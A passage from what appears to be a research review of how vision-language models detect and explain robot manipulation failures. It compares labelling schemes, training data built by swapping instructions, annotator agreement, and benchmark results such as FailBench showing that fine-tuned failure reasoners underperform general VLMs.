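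In this kind of dataset, the same movement is labeled a success when paired with one sentence and a failure when paired with another. In the formula, the label y for a fixed video depends only on whether two sentences match, not on how the movement came about.

A researcher could pair the LIBERO-Goal demonstration of putting the bowl on the stove with the instruction "put the cream cheese on the stove". The resulting training example would look much like OpenVLA's mistake and could help a VLM recognise that mistake as a failure. But the demonstration itself contains no mistake, because the demonstrator was supposed to move the bowl and did.

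OpenVLA received the cream-cheese instruction but moved the bowl. The label would be the same whether the policy misread the instruction, followed a habit or reached for a familiar place, because it describes a mismatch between the movement and the instruction, not the policy's goal.

Grislain and colleagues attribute semantic misalignment to incorrect high-level understanding. That is a reasonable hypothesis about robots that make such errors, but the paper's training data can't be used to test it, because the failures are expert demonstrations paired with another task's instruction.

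The researchers tested I-FailSense on 400 failures they had generated using AHA's method, about 85% of them control errors. It flagged 89% of the failures, although it had been trained only on swapped instructions. The test contained no successes, so it doesn't measure the false alarm rate. The researchers explain the result by arguing that both kinds of failure require the model to check whether the motion fits the instruction. If so, the model has learned a general check that can work equally well on a slipping grasp and a misread instruction without distinguishing between them.

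Swapping a clip's instruction can also mislabel the clip as a failure. An arm putting a bowl on the stove and an arm putting it in a drawer may begin with the same grasp, so a short clip of that grasp fits both instructions. *CounterAlign* (2026), which uses altered instructions to help train VLAs, warns that counting every altered example as a failure would introduce systematic errors. It therefore treats some altered examples as unlabelled, meaning they may be right or wrong.

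*RoboReward* (2026) applies the swap to reward models, which score how well a robot has done. It writes new commands that a successful video would fulfil only partly or not at all, and uses a VLM to filter out commands that make no sense or scores that don't fit. It also cuts successful videos short while keeping the original command, to produce examples of partial progress. In a video cut early, the robot appears to have stalled, although it went on to finish the task.

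### Labels from people and warehouse logs

People can also label failures that already exist. Zeng and colleagues did this for the ViFailback system (CVPR 2026), collecting 5,202 recordings of a real two-armed robot attempting 100 tasks. People steered the arms by remote control in 4,995 recordings, and the policy π0.5 controlled them in the other 207.

Writing a careful explanation of each failure would take a long time, so the annotators do little writing. They mark the moment and type of failure with sliders and buttons, then draw on the video frame to show what the robot should have done. They have seven symbols to draw with, including a coloured arrow for the direction in which the gripper should move and a crosshair for the correct object. A large VLM turns these annotations into a written reason for the failure and a suggestion for recovery, and people check and correct the text. The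 researchers used the resulting dataset of 58,128 questions and answers to fine-tune a smaller VLM.

This avoids the artificial look of simulated failures but doesn't give annotators any more access to the cause. One of ViFailback's four failure types is task planning, which includes choosing the wrong object. People were steering the robot in at least 95% of the 4,545 failures, so the person at the controls chose the wrong object in nearly all such cases, and the label records how an annotator classified the movement afterwards.

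RoboFAC takes the answers to five of its eight question types directly from the record of the fault. GPT-4o writes the answers to the other three, an explanation and two kinds of correction, using the video and the record. As with Guardian's traces, the model that writes the explanation is given the correct answer first.

*Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on a fixed list of failures reduces explanation to classification, because the model learns to pick one of the sentences it has seen. *AHA* acknowledges a similar limitation, that its explanations stay close to the failures in its training data.

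The ARMOR model uses data from warehouse robots that move items between containers. Some of the failures, such as a book falling open during the transfer, would be hard to list in advance. The robots' logs record whether a transfer succeeded, but human annotators have to write the explanations. One of the warehouse datasets has 3,000 examples with only a success-or-failure verdict and 600 that also have an explanation. ARMOR therefore has separate outputs for verdicts and explanations. The verdict output is trained on every example, and the explanation output is trained only on those that have an explanation.

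The model then revises its work. It receives its previous verdict and explanation along with the video, and produces both again. It makes several such attempts in parallel and keeps the one with the lowest score

C = H_verdict + 0.1 · H_explanation

where H is entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs. Low entropy means that the model is confident. The revisions stop when C stops falling. In tests on simulated failures, another language model rated how closely ARMOR's explanations matched the reference answers, and the average rose from 0.475 to 0.717 over three rounds of revision.

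Revision removes some obvious contradictions. Before fine-tuning, ARMOR's base model described one transfer as successful and then answered that it had failed. Qi and colleagues observe that ARMOR tends to correct its explanation to fit its verdict, because the verdict is usually more reliable. In one example, the model detects a failure but explains it wrongly, then changes the explanation to agree that there was a failure, and finally gives an accurate account. Agreement with a correct verdict rules out explanations that describe a success, but doesn't establish which of the many possible causes of failure is the right one.

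The human explanations also have limits. One reference answer describes a suction gripper that touches an item, tries to lift it and moves away without it. This is more informative than "failed grasp" and covers failures that no list anticipated, but it omits the reason the suction failed to hold. ARMOR's freer language makes its descriptions more precise, but how much that improves attribution depends on whether the annotators knew the cause.

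### Using an explanation to recover

Researchers often judge these models by whether they help robots succeed. When AHA replaced GPT-4 models in three applications, success rates rose by an average of 21.4%. The three results were quite different:

| Application | AHA's role | Gain over the GPT-4 model |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, five simulated tasks | Explains failures so that a language model can rewrite the reward | 22.34% |
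| Task and motion planning, three tasks | Explains failed plans and checks new ones | 36.7% |
| Generating demonstrations, four tasks | Checks whether each sub-task is complete | 5% |

More than half of the combined gain comes from the planning experiment, which had only ten trials per task. In the last application, AHA verified sub-tasks, so the 5% gain reflects better detection more than better explanations.

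As with REFLECT's corrected plans, an explanation can help without being correct, partly because the robot gets another try. RoboFAC tested its model with a VLA on four tasks with a real arm. The policy succeeded in 30% of first attempts. Allowing up to five attempts raised this to 47.5% without advice and 61.25% with RoboFAC's advice about how to move the gripper. Retrying without advice therefore achieved 17.5 of the 31.25 points gained.

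The kind of advice also mattered. RoboFAC's higher-level advice, about which sub-tasks to perform, brought the final success rate to only 50%, the same as advice from the model it was fine-tuned from. Directions for moving the gripper worked better, but giving them requires little insight into the cause of the failure. If the gripper is too far to the right, "move left" is good advice whether the camera was badly calibrated, the demonstrations were sloppy or the network misjudged the distance.

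Guardian's tests on a real robot suggest the same. They covered three tasks with 3D-LOTUS++, and in half the attempts a person moved an object or swapped it for a wrong one. After a failed check, the robot could retry up to three times.

| Checker | Undisturbed attempts | Disturbed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 of 60 | 9 of 60 |
| VLM without failure training | 28 of 60 | 25 of 60 |
| Guardian | 44 of 60 | 38 of 60 |

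Even the VLM without failure training nearly tripled the number of successes when someone interfered. It also made the robot perform worse when nobody interfered, which the researchers attributed to its poor ability to tell success from failure. Guardian's training largely fixed that problem. In the disturbed attempts, a checker could help by noticing that a step was incomplete, without recognising that a person's interference had caused the trouble.

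Zeng and colleagues found a similar benefit when ViFailback supervised π0.5 on three new tasks. In one version, ViFailback drew its correction on the camera image and a separate controller moved the gripper to follow it. Successes rose from 32 to 47 out of 63 attempts. The controller carried out these corrections in place of π0.5, so they could work even if ViFailback had misidentified the cause of π0.5's failure.

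## What do the labels refer to when the policy has no separate parts?

A correction can work without a correct diagnosis, but an engineer who wants to retrain the policy needs to know what a label such as "planning error" refers to. Published schemes classify even the bowl on the stove differently. REFLECT, AHA, RoboFAC and Guardian each use their own categories. *Grasp-Then-Plan with Failure Attribution* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026) adds another set for a robot that first chooses a grasp and then hands control to a separate policy. Its three classes are a grasp that doesn't suit the task, a grasp that slips, and a failure of planning or control after the grasp.

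### One failure, five schemes

| Scheme | Main categories | What decides between them | Label for the bowl on the stove |
|---|---|---|---|
| REFLECT, by Liu and colleagues | Execution, planning | Whether every subgoal check passed | Execution failure |
| *AHA* | Object-centric, action-centric | Which of seven faults the movement matches | Wrong target object |
| *RoboFAC* | Task planning, motion planning, execution control | Which value departs from the correct one | Wrong object, a task planning error |
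| *Guardian* | Planning, execution | Whether the written plan already contained the mistake | Planning if the plan named the bowl, otherwise execution |
| Grasp-Then-Plan, by Xu and colleagues | Unsuitable grasp, unstable grasp, planning or control | Whether the task usually succeeds with the same grasp | No clear class |

AHA's list divides failures into object-centric ones, such as a slip, and action-centric ones, such as a wrong rotation, rather than into perception, planning and execution failures. Its label for the bowl, "wrong target object", does not specify the cause.

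*RoboFAC* starts from the same observable fact but classifies it under task planning, which implies a bad plan or a failure to connect words to objects. The label therefore makes a claim about the inside of the policy based on something a camera can record.

The bowl failure fits another of RoboFAC's levels almost as well. The gripper also went to the wrong position, which RoboFAC counts as a motion planning error and attributes to limited spatial reasoning or an inaccurate mapping from instructions to poses. Mapping instructions and images to movements is all OpenVLA does. If the network treats "cream cheese" as a place, as Li's experiments suggest for other models, "wrong position" may even be the better description.

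Guardian's training data includes "wrong object manipulated" under both planning and execution, so the label depends on whether the written plan named the bowl. For OpenVLA, as with REFLECT, an engineer would have to supply the plan, which the policy itself never used. That plan would almost certainly name the cream cheese, so the failure would count as an execution failure.

Xu and colleagues get their training labels by repetition. They keep a grasp g fixed, run the later policy K times with small variations, and calculate

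q(g) = (number of successful runs) / K

If q(g) is high and one run fails, Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to the later policy, since the grasp was evidently good enough. If q(g) is low and the object slips or drops, they attribute the failure to the grasp. If the robot gripped the bowl firmly instead of the cream cheese, the cream cheese would never reach the stove, so q(g) would be zero, but nothing would slip. They discard ambiguous cases like this or spread the label over several classes. The "unsuitable grasp" class could be stretched to cover the bowl, but it is meant for a gripper that holds the right object in the wrong way.

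Some failures are even harder to label. Srivastava and Aqlan also gave OpenVLA instructions that forbade a task, using five phrasings, and it carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 rollouts. The robot grasped the named object securely and did the steps in order, so none of AHA's seven modes describes the failure. RoboFAC compares each value with the correct one, but an instruction that only forbids something specifies no correct values.

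### Labels for components and labels for behaviour

In a modular robot, "planning error" refers to a component that an engineer can inspect. The engineer can find the incorrect line in the planner's output, such as "move the bowl", correct it and run the robot again. If the robot then succeeds, that is good evidence that the label was right.

OpenVLA has no written plan to read or correct. Calling its failure a planning error means only that the arm moved as a planning robot's arm would have moved if its plan had been "put the bowl on the stove". The label fits whether the network misread the instruction, followed a habit tied to the scene or reached for a familiar place, so it cannot help anyone choose between those explanations.

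A VLA does have internal structure, however. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) reports experiments on three VLAs in which researchers copied activations from one run into another and observed how the actions changed. In the early and middle layers, the network's representation of the target noun determined which object the robot selected. In later layers, the text positions carried spatial information that could redirect the movement. These divisions don't match the usual categories, because a fault in the noun's representation could reasonably count as a misread word, a misperceived object or a wrong choice of step.

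Inspecting a policy's internal state can still provide information that a video label can't. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) examines 45 rollouts in which π0.5 carried out a familiar task other than the instructed one. It compares the internal state that the network reads when generating actions with the states produced by the same scene and each of ten task instructions. In 34 of the 45 rollouts, the closest match was the state for the task the robot actually carried out, whereas guessing would give four or five matches. In most of these rollouts, the internal state probably already reflected the wrong task before the network produced a movement.

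Without evidence of this kind, a labeller can classify failures by the robot's behaviour. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* does this for GPT-6-Astra, a general-purpose VLM that chose each gripper position directly. The study has no "memory failure" class for the 63 failures, although the benchmark was designed to test memory.

Its largest class, with 25 cases, is "premature completion", in which the model declared the task finished too early. In 23 of these, the robot had to move a cube in the way shown in a video, by pushing it with the gripper or with a stick. The label is correct whether or not the model remembered the video, but the model's first description named the right way of moving the cube every time, which suggests that it did. The simulator also required an open gripper at the end, and the model stopped with the gripper closed, in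 11 cases still holding the stick.

In the button-pressing task, the model's descriptions of its actions helped separate unintended contact from late presses. In 12 cases, the model described its last action as moving closer without pressing and commanded a height of 3.2 to 4.0 cm, but the fingertips pressed the button. In 11 others, the last action was an intended press, with a commanded height of 0.8 to 1.8 cm, but it came too late. The researchers used the descriptions as evidence of which action was intended, but not as evidence that the model's count was right. They never checked the count against the cube's position.

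### Repair without an internal cause

A label for behaviour can still guide a repair, and *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* gives perhaps the best evidence. Its mobile robot has a language-model planner that gives short instructions to a VLA. The original version completed 19 of 100 long household tasks. The researchers labelled the 81 failures, then added a remedy for each common type. They gave the planner example procedures and a visual memory, had the robot reposition its base when it was parked badly, and added small corrections to the gripper's position.

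The completed system succeeded in 47 of the same 100 attempts. In new attempts in different scenes, it succeeded 49% of the time, compared with 18% for the original. Errors in choosing where to put an object fell from 9 to 0, bad approaches or base positions from 11 to 1, and misaligned or empty grasps from 10 to 3.

The VLA stayed the same. To correct a grasp, the system located the target with a depth camera and moved the gripper towards it, which required knowing that the gripper tended to miss but not why it missed. But the researchers could read the planner's decisions. This robot therefore had component labels for planning and behavioural labels for much of what happened inside the VLA, and both kinds led to useful changes.

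Xu and colleagues are open about using labels in this practical way. Their model outputs a probability for each class, which they combine into two weights:

w_grasp = p(unsuitable grasp) + p(unstable grasp)

w_policy = p(planning or control)

A failure with a high w_policy gets more weight in retraining the later policy, while a high w_grasp leads to changes in how the robot chooses grasps. The probabilities allocate what the paper calls "operational responsibility", and it says the classes need not be mutually exclusive physical causes. Responsibility can be divided this way even when the later policy is a VLA, because the framework puts a separate grasping stage before it.

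When OpenVLA picks up the bowl by mistake, the label "wrong object" is enough for the robot to put it back and try again, perhaps with a reworded instruction. Choosing what to change in training also requires knowing whether the policy misread the instruction or picked up the bowl out of habit, because the two problems need different data.

### Why perception errors are hard to see from outside

None of the five schemes has perception as a main category, even though people often speak of perception errors. The omission makes sense for anyone working from video, which shows what was in front of the robot but not how the policy represented it.

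Even if the video shows the bowl and the cream cheese side by side in good light, the network may have confused them. If the arm had hidden the cream cheese, a perception error would be more plausible, but the policy might have reached for the bowl even with the cream cheese in view. To establish a perception error, an observer needs to know both what was visible and what the policy registered, and OpenVLA's log contains only the images.

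Siyao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HumanCLAW*, had both kinds of information. They tested nine VLMs as controllers of a simulated human body, which had to find an object in a house, walk to it and, in about half of the episodes, sit on it. Every half second, the VLM wrote down which objects it could see and chose a skill such as walking or turning. The simulator recorded how many pixels of the target were in view. Fixed rules then compared the two records:

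- **Target in view but not seen:** the target covered at least 100 pixels of the 512 × 512 image at some point, but the model never mentioned seeing it.
- **Target hallucination:** the model had found the target earlier but did not reach it. In the final image, the target covered fewer than 100 pixels, but the model still reported seeing it.
- **Lost target:** the pixel count was the same as in a hallucination, but the model no longer reported seeing the target.

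Siyao and colleagues class a hallucination as a perception failure and a lost target as a reasoning failure, but the two differ only in what the model wrote. Two episodes with identical images and movements could therefore get different labels, and no one could tell them apart from the video alone.

Perception was a secondary problem. Not acknowledging a target in view accounted for 23% of the failures to find the object, while incoherent searching accounted for 38%. Hallucinations accounted for 9% of the failures to reach an object already found.

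These labels also have limits. A target could count as "in view" at one hundred pixels, about 0.04% of the image, and still be very hard to recognise. As with any policy that writes out its reasoning, the model's written account may also differ from what determined its choice of skill.

Another limit, Siyao and colleagues point out, is that the boundary between decisions and execution depends on the list of skills. Walking, turning and sitting are separate skills in their system, and the simulated body performs them reliably. When a model reaches the seat but fails to sit on it, the most common reason (58% of cases) is that it chooses to sit where there is nothing underneath, which they count as the model's mistake. If "sit on the sofa" were a single skill, the same fall would look like a failure to execute a correct decision.

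The rules can't be applied to OpenVLA. A researcher could count the pixels belonging to the cream cheese, because LIBERO is a simulator, but OpenVLA outputs nothing to compare with that count.

### The earliest error, and how far people agree

Long tasks often contain several errors, and labellers need a rule for choosing one. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* uses the earliest error that the robot never recovers from:

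t* = the first time t at which an error occurs that stays uncorrected and prevents the task from being completed

The reviewers mark every candidate error, then look at the robot's next three attempts to replan. If the robot completes the affected step within those attempts, they drop the error. If it doesn't, they check the rest of the recording for a later correction. Suppose a robot misses a cup, never picks it up, and then goes through the motions of placing it on a shelf. The reviewers label this a grasping failure. If the robot picks up the cup on its second try but places it badly, they label it a placement failure.

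This rule keeps a single mistake from producing several labels, but the chosen error may not have been the only obstacle. As the researchers fixed the planning and positioning problems, more attempts got far enough to fail at manipulation. And when a failure needs two causes at once, the earlier one isn't necessarily the more important.

HumanCLAW's rules also give each failure a single label, but they base it on position in a fixed list rather than on time. A body that comes within 20 cm of the target and never stops is labeled "unaware" of having arrived, even if the model was also hallucinating the target at the end. Applying these rules by computer always produces the same labels, but reordering the list could change them.

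People are less predictable, so *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* measured their agreement. Three reviewers independently sorted 30 failed episodes into task planning, navigation and base positioning, or manipulation. All three agreed on 26. The study also reports Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P is the average share of reviewer pairs who agree about an episode, and P_e is the share expected if reviewers assigned labels at random in the observed proportions. If two of the three reviewers agreed on each of the remaining four episodes, P is about 0.91. The final categories contained 7, 8 and 15 episodes, so P_e is about 0.38. These values give the reported κ of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

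A second test used 11 narrower categories, such as "unstable grasp or slippage", on another 30 episodes. The reviewers did not know which version of the robot they were watching. They all agreed on 24 episodes (κ = 0.79). Most disagreements were about closely related failures, such as whether an object had been placed badly or had slipped on the way.

The reviewers agreed strongly, but they had a lot of help. They could read the planner's history and the simulator's record of where every object was, and they had a detailed rule for choosing among errors. During the main labelling, they also checked suggestions from Codex, an AI agent that had diagnosed each failure three times. If they saw the same suggestions before the agreement test, their answers may have been more alike as a result.

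RoboFAC also reports an agreement score of 0.86, using a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha. Two annotators rated sample quality on a four-point scale, so the score gives little evidence about whether people would independently name the same cause.

High agreement shows that people can apply a scheme consistently, which is necessary for training and testing a failure reasoner. The categories may still not correspond to anything inside the policy. For the bowl on the stove, the earliest-error rule would probably lead all three reviewers to the moment when the gripper turned towards the bowl. Whatever made it turn happened earlier, inside the network, and the reviewers couldn't use the recording to settle a disagreement about it.

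## How accurate are failure reasoners on failures they were not built around?

A failure reasoner has to recognise that an attempt failed before it can name a cause. Most published scores for this step come from recordings that the model's developers collected or altered, often with a single robot. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on recordings from many laboratories, and the best model misjudged about one attempt in four.

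### Detection on unfamiliar recordings

FailBench contains 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, two of them simulated. Each attempt comes with an instruction, a recording and the source's label of success or failure. About three quarters of the failures were unintentional and happened while a policy or a person controlled the arm. In most of the rest, someone made the mistake deliberately or created the failure afterwards by changing the data.

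The benchmark tests detection only. It doesn't ask for a cause, and it excludes planning failures. (The boundary is loose in practice. FailBench includes all 30 of REFLECT's real-robot episodes, and Liu and colleagues class 14 of them as planning failures.)

The main score is balanced accuracy, averaged so that each source counts equally. It excludes the REFLECT episodes because they include no successes. Gemini 3 Flash came first with 0.77, followed by Gemma-4-31B with 0.75, then GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-8B with 0.69 each. All four are general-purpose VLMs with no robotics training. The specialists, which were fine-tuned on robot failures, did worse. The table compares each specialist with its base model, the general VLM it was fine-tuned from, using the same prompt and inputs.

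| Specialist | Specialist's score | Base model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense | 0.503 | 0.506 |

All five failure reasoners scored below their base models, although Guardian and FailSense (the model from *I-FailSense*) roughly tied with theirs. On FailBench, which includes successes as well as failures, FailSense did no better than chance.

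Fine-tuning helped Guardian on data like its own and did slight harm elsewhere, so its average combines two very different results. On the two sources that its developers built, Guardian scored 0.74 and 0.85, while its base model scored 0.58 and 0.56. On the other eleven, Guardian averaged 0.60 and the base model 0.64. The two sources from Guardian's developers are also the only ones that supply just the first and last frames, the format Guardian trained on. The rest supply video, and the unfamiliar input may account for some of the drop.

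### Why the published scores are higher

RoboFAC-7B's developers reported 80.6% accuracy on their real-robot recordings. Navasardyan and colleagues drew 30 failures and 30 successes from the same recordings. The model labelled all 30 failures correctly, but it also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures:

balanced accuracy = ½ · (30/30 + 2/30) = 0.53

The original test had 960 failures and only 244 successes. With the same error rates, plain accuracy on that mix would be

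(960/1204) · (30/30) + (244/1204) · (2/30) = 0.81

which is almost exactly the published figure. A program that called every attempt a failure would score 0.80 without looking at the video. On ViFailback's test set, the same program would score 0.89. ViFailback-8B, like RoboFAC-7B, labelled nearly everything in FailBench a failure.

The evidence for Guardian is less clear. *Guardian* reports an accuracy of 0.86 on 153 execution checks from RoboFail, REFLECT's dataset, and 0.70 on 30 planning checks, compared with 0.80 and 0.67 for GPT-4o. The planning scores differ by only one correct answer, 21 against 20, and the 95% confidence interval for Guardian's planning score runs from about 52% to 83%. Yet when Navasardyan and colleagues tested Guardian on the 30 real-robot episodes from RoboFail, it recognised only 9 of the failures.

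These results are compatible because the tests differ. An execution check covers one subtask, while a FailBench verdict covers the whole episode. A failed episode usually contains several successful subtasks, and a model that leans towards "success" tends to get those right. In Guardian's table, RoboFAC-7B scored 0.25 on the 153 execution checks. If it was labelling nearly everything a failure there too, only about a quarter of the checks were failures, and answering "success" every time would have scored about 0.75.

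The way developers make failures can also help a detector. To fake a lack of progress, for example, Guardian's developers use a recording's first image as its last. A real camera would almost never produce two identical images, so a model can learn to look for the duplicate. Guardian caught 96% of failures with no progress, its best result for any kind of execution failure, but only 61% of those in which the right object ended up in the wrong place or state. But a robot that really achieved nothing might be just as easy to spot, so the 96% doesn't prove that Guardian relied on the duplicate image.

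Whether failures were staged explains only part of the difficulty. The 13 models average about 0.65 on the four FailBench sources with deliberate or manufactured failures and about 0.60 on the eight with natural ones (calculated from the reported scores). For Gemini 3 Flash, the gap is about seven points. Average scores vary much more between individual sources, from 0.52 on the hardest to 0.72 on the easiest, but the sources also differ in robot, camera position and task.

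Some of the disagreements may also come from errors in the benchmark's verdicts. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of the benchmark by hand and replaced attempts whose verdict was wrong or ambiguous, but kept the sources' labels for the rest. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failed episodes on another robot system. About a quarter of those episodes involved a success condition that the instruction didn't mention or that contradicted it. A detector that reads only the instruction could get such an episode right only by luck.

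### Contact and the bias towards success

The models did best when they could see whether an object had moved to the right place. Gemma scored 0.95 on RoboFAC's real recordings. The hardest source was REASSEMBLE, in which a person steers an arm through assembly tasks, and no model scored above 0.60 on it. Success in these tasks depends on contact, such as whether a peg is fully seated, and the evidence may occupy only a few dozen pixels in an image of the whole workspace.

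This explanation is plausible, but Navasardyan and colleagues based it on looking through examples and didn't label each attempt in the benchmark by the kind of evidence it required. The easiest source also has only 60 attempts, and its failures were staged. A more direct test would give the models better evidence of contact. Four of the sources recorded force or sound, which FailBench doesn't use, and REFLECT's results suggest that sound can help.

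In many of the missed failures that the researchers examined, Gemma's written reasoning also mentioned the relevant uncertainty, but Gemma still answered "success". In one failed stacking attempt, the reasoning ended with "Is there any reason to believe it failed? No." In another episode, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. The bowl was empty, but Gemma's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside it. In a third episode, three cameras filmed a gripper near some grapes, which looked held from one angle but were plainly still on the table from the other two. Gemma received all three views and again answered "success".

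The researchers read only a small share of the errors, mostly from this one model, and followed no fixed protocol. The Guardian paper's counts also suggest a bias towards reporting success. Across four datasets, Guardian correctly confirmed 91% of successful actions but caught only 76% of failed ones. For plans, the figures were 92% and 85%. Among incorrect plans, it did worst on those that named the wrong object, such as the bowl instead of the cream cheese, catching 63% of them. RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B have the opposite bias and lean heavily towards reporting failure.

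It matters whether a detector tends to report false successes or false failures. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) describes an experiment on robots in which a VLM gives commands to a VLA and a success detector determines when each command is complete. The researchers corrupted the detector's verdicts at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%. At 10% the robot performed no worse. At higher rates, false successes hurt performance far more than false failures, probably because the VLM moved on to the next command before the robot had finished the last one. False failures may be more harmful in practice, because the researchers introduced each error independently, so the next check usually corrected it. A real detector looking at the same scene may repeat its mistake.

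Longer reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when its answer was wrong and 1,464 when it was right. Harder cases may take longer to discuss, but the errors don't seem to come from too little reasoning. Combining models didn't help much either. A majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone, and used about three times as much compute.

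Navasardyan and colleagues had somewhat more success with changing the images:

1. A VLM receives four frames and the instruction, and draws a box around the region that should settle the outcome.
2. The software crops the fixed cameras' images to that box and leaves moving cameras' images whole.
3. The detector judges the cropped recording with its usual prompt.

With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. The crop corrected 223 verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 63 out of 2,166. The largest improvement was 10.7 points, on a simulated source with small objects in a wide scene, but three sources got worse by 2 to 4.5 points. In a separate comparison with Gemma as the detector, blacking out everything outside the box worked nearly as well as cropping, and enlarging the crop lost most of the gain. This suggests the method helps by removing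 distractions. On REASSEMBLE, the best version reached only 0.65.

FailBench's panel doesn't include the strongest recent models. *MotorMind* (Li, Song et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 80 questions about whether a simulated robot had completed a subgoal. It answered 66 correctly (82.5%), while five smaller or faster models scored between 47.5% and 65%. GPT-6 Astra's confidence interval is wide, at about 73% to 89%, and short simulated steps can't be compared directly with FailBench's full attempts, but its lead is large enough to suggest that detection improves with general ability. It scored lower, 76.25%, on whether a movement had made progress towards the subgoal. When one of the faster models controlled a robot, claiming completion too early was a major source of failure, which fits the bias towards success.

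### Naming the cause

A model can be good at detecting failures and poor at classifying them. *ProTracer* (Dong, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues, 2026) measured both abilities on FailTime, a benchmark with short recordings averaging 12 seconds and long ones averaging 54 seconds. The paper's system, also called ProTracer, uses arm and gripper readings to pick the important frames, then describes the movement between them in words for a VLM.

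| Model | Detection, short | Failure type, short | Detection, long | Failure type, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 95.8% | 49.5% | 67.0% | 38.6% |
| ViFailback-8B | 97.8% | 57.6% | 68.0% | 12.3% |
| ProTracer | 99.3% | 72.9% | 87.0% | 57.9% |

Gemini-3.1-pro detected nearly all the short failures but got the type right only about half the time. ViFailback-8B did better on the short recordings, but these were not entirely new to it because it had trained on part of the ViFailback dataset. Its accuracy on failure type fell to 12.3% on the long recordings. ProTracer's lead suggests that some of the missing information is in the robot's own readings. Giving Gemini the raw readings raised its accuracy on failure type to 60.3% for short recordings but made no difference for long ones.

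The failure types in FailTime describe events such as a misplaced object or a gripper that opened too soon, so a reasoner could get a perfect score without identifying what went wrong inside the policy. The same is true of a benchmark in *Recover, Don't Just Continue* (2026), which scores the verdict and the cause as separate fields. A "cause" answer is correct if it identifies the object, the physical relation and the observable outcome, so a plain description of the failure could pass.

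*F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a VLM to diagnose each of a policy's failures on a real robot, then rebuilds the scene in simulation and retrains the policy on variations of it. To find out how well VLMs name causes, the paper tests several current models on the ViFailback benchmark without adapting them to it. The models choose among four causes: task planning, the gripper's position and orientation, whether the gripper was open or closed, and human intervention.

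The best model, GPT-5.6-Terra, was right 65.4% of the time. Guessing at random among four causes would score 25%, but always choosing the most common cause could score higher. Claude models often defaulted to one cause, the gripper's position and orientation. An engineer learns little from a model that gives the same answer for most failures, even when that answer is right.

In two of the failures that Yu and colleagues describe, the system confused planning errors with gripper position errors. In a task with a marker, the annotators found a planning error in the first subtask, but the system attributed the failure to the gripper's position in the third. In a task with a toy duck, the system attributed the failure to an early planning error, but the annotators had identified a badly positioned gripper near the end. Both kinds of error can leave an object in the wrong place, and choosing between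 them requires deciding which earlier event caused the failure.

### A higher score on familiar tasks

Yu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 on 80 failed attempts from eight of their own tasks. The model had to name both the stage that failed, such as grasping or placing, and the underlying cause. An answer counted as correct only if both matched the human annotation.

To diagnose a failure, the software first finds the moments when the images change most and arranges frames from around each one into a storyboard. GPT-5.5 examines every storyboard for signs of failure and compares the start of the attempt with the end. It then returns to the earliest storyboard with evidence of a failure, looks for the first visible anomaly, and combines all the findings into one diagnosis. Returning to the earliest evidence is meant to keep the model from mistaking a consequence, such as an empty gripper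 over the basket, for the cause.

GPT-5.5 diagnosed 69 of the 80 attempts correctly, or 86%, with a confidence interval of about 77% to 92%. A second try at the eleven it got wrong fixed five, bringing the total to 74, but an engineer without the annotations wouldn't know which diagnoses to repeat. Of the six that remained wrong, four involved a slight change in the camera's viewpoint and two involved a change in lighting.

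The gap between 86% and 65% resembles the gap in detection scores. The 80 attempts came from the researchers' own robot, with two synchronised cameras and a list of likely causes written for the tasks. The models also differed, so the familiar setting may not explain the whole difference. In both tests, the attempts were already known to be failures. In ordinary use, F4R relies on a separate success checker for each task, so it never diagnoses failures that the checker misses.

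### Checking a diagnosis in simulation

Because the VLM is often wrong, F4R tests its diagnosis before accepting it. It rebuilds the scene in simulation with the suspected conditions and runs the original policy there. If the policy succeeds in at most 70% of attempts, F4R treats the weakness as reproduced and accepts the diagnosis. Otherwise, it repeats the diagnosis and reconstruction. After three rejections, it stops diagnosing and varies the scene broadly.

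The threshold makes this a weak test of the cause. Under ordinary conditions on the real robot, the original policy succeeded in only 50% to 70% of attempts, depending on the task. An accurate reconstruction of an ordinary scene could therefore pass the check even if it left out whatever caused the failure. Policies also had lower success rates in the simulator than on the real robot in 19 of the 24 comparisons that Yu and colleagues report, which makes the check even easier to pass.

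The diagnoses still seem to have made retraining more effective. In four real-robot tasks under the conditions that had caused trouble, the policy succeeded in 72 of 80 attempts after training on scenes chosen by diagnosis, compared with 62 of 80 after training on broadly varied scenes. To choose those scenes, it was enough to identify conditions the policy handled badly, such as an unusual drawer angle. To show that the drawer angle caused a particular failure, the researchers would also have to restore the usual angle, change nothing else, and see whether the policy succeeded.

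## When can the cause be found only by intervening?

Restoring the drawer's usual angle and rerunning the policy would be an intervention, a test that changes only the suspected cause. On a real robot this means putting every object back where it was, so reading the cause from a sufficiently detailed recording would be much less work. But for some failures, no recording is detailed enough. In *Which Hand Was Late?* (2026), Bonin, Strickland and Durand built a simulated task in which they could calculate how much can be learned from a recording.

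### A cause that no sensor records

Two robot arms try to open a locked cabinet door. One puts a square key in the lock and turns it while the other pushes the door. The key springs back when released, so the door opens only if the second arm pushes hard enough while the key is turned. The simulator sets the required force at random for each attempt, between 20 and 700 newtons, and none of the robot's sensors measures it.

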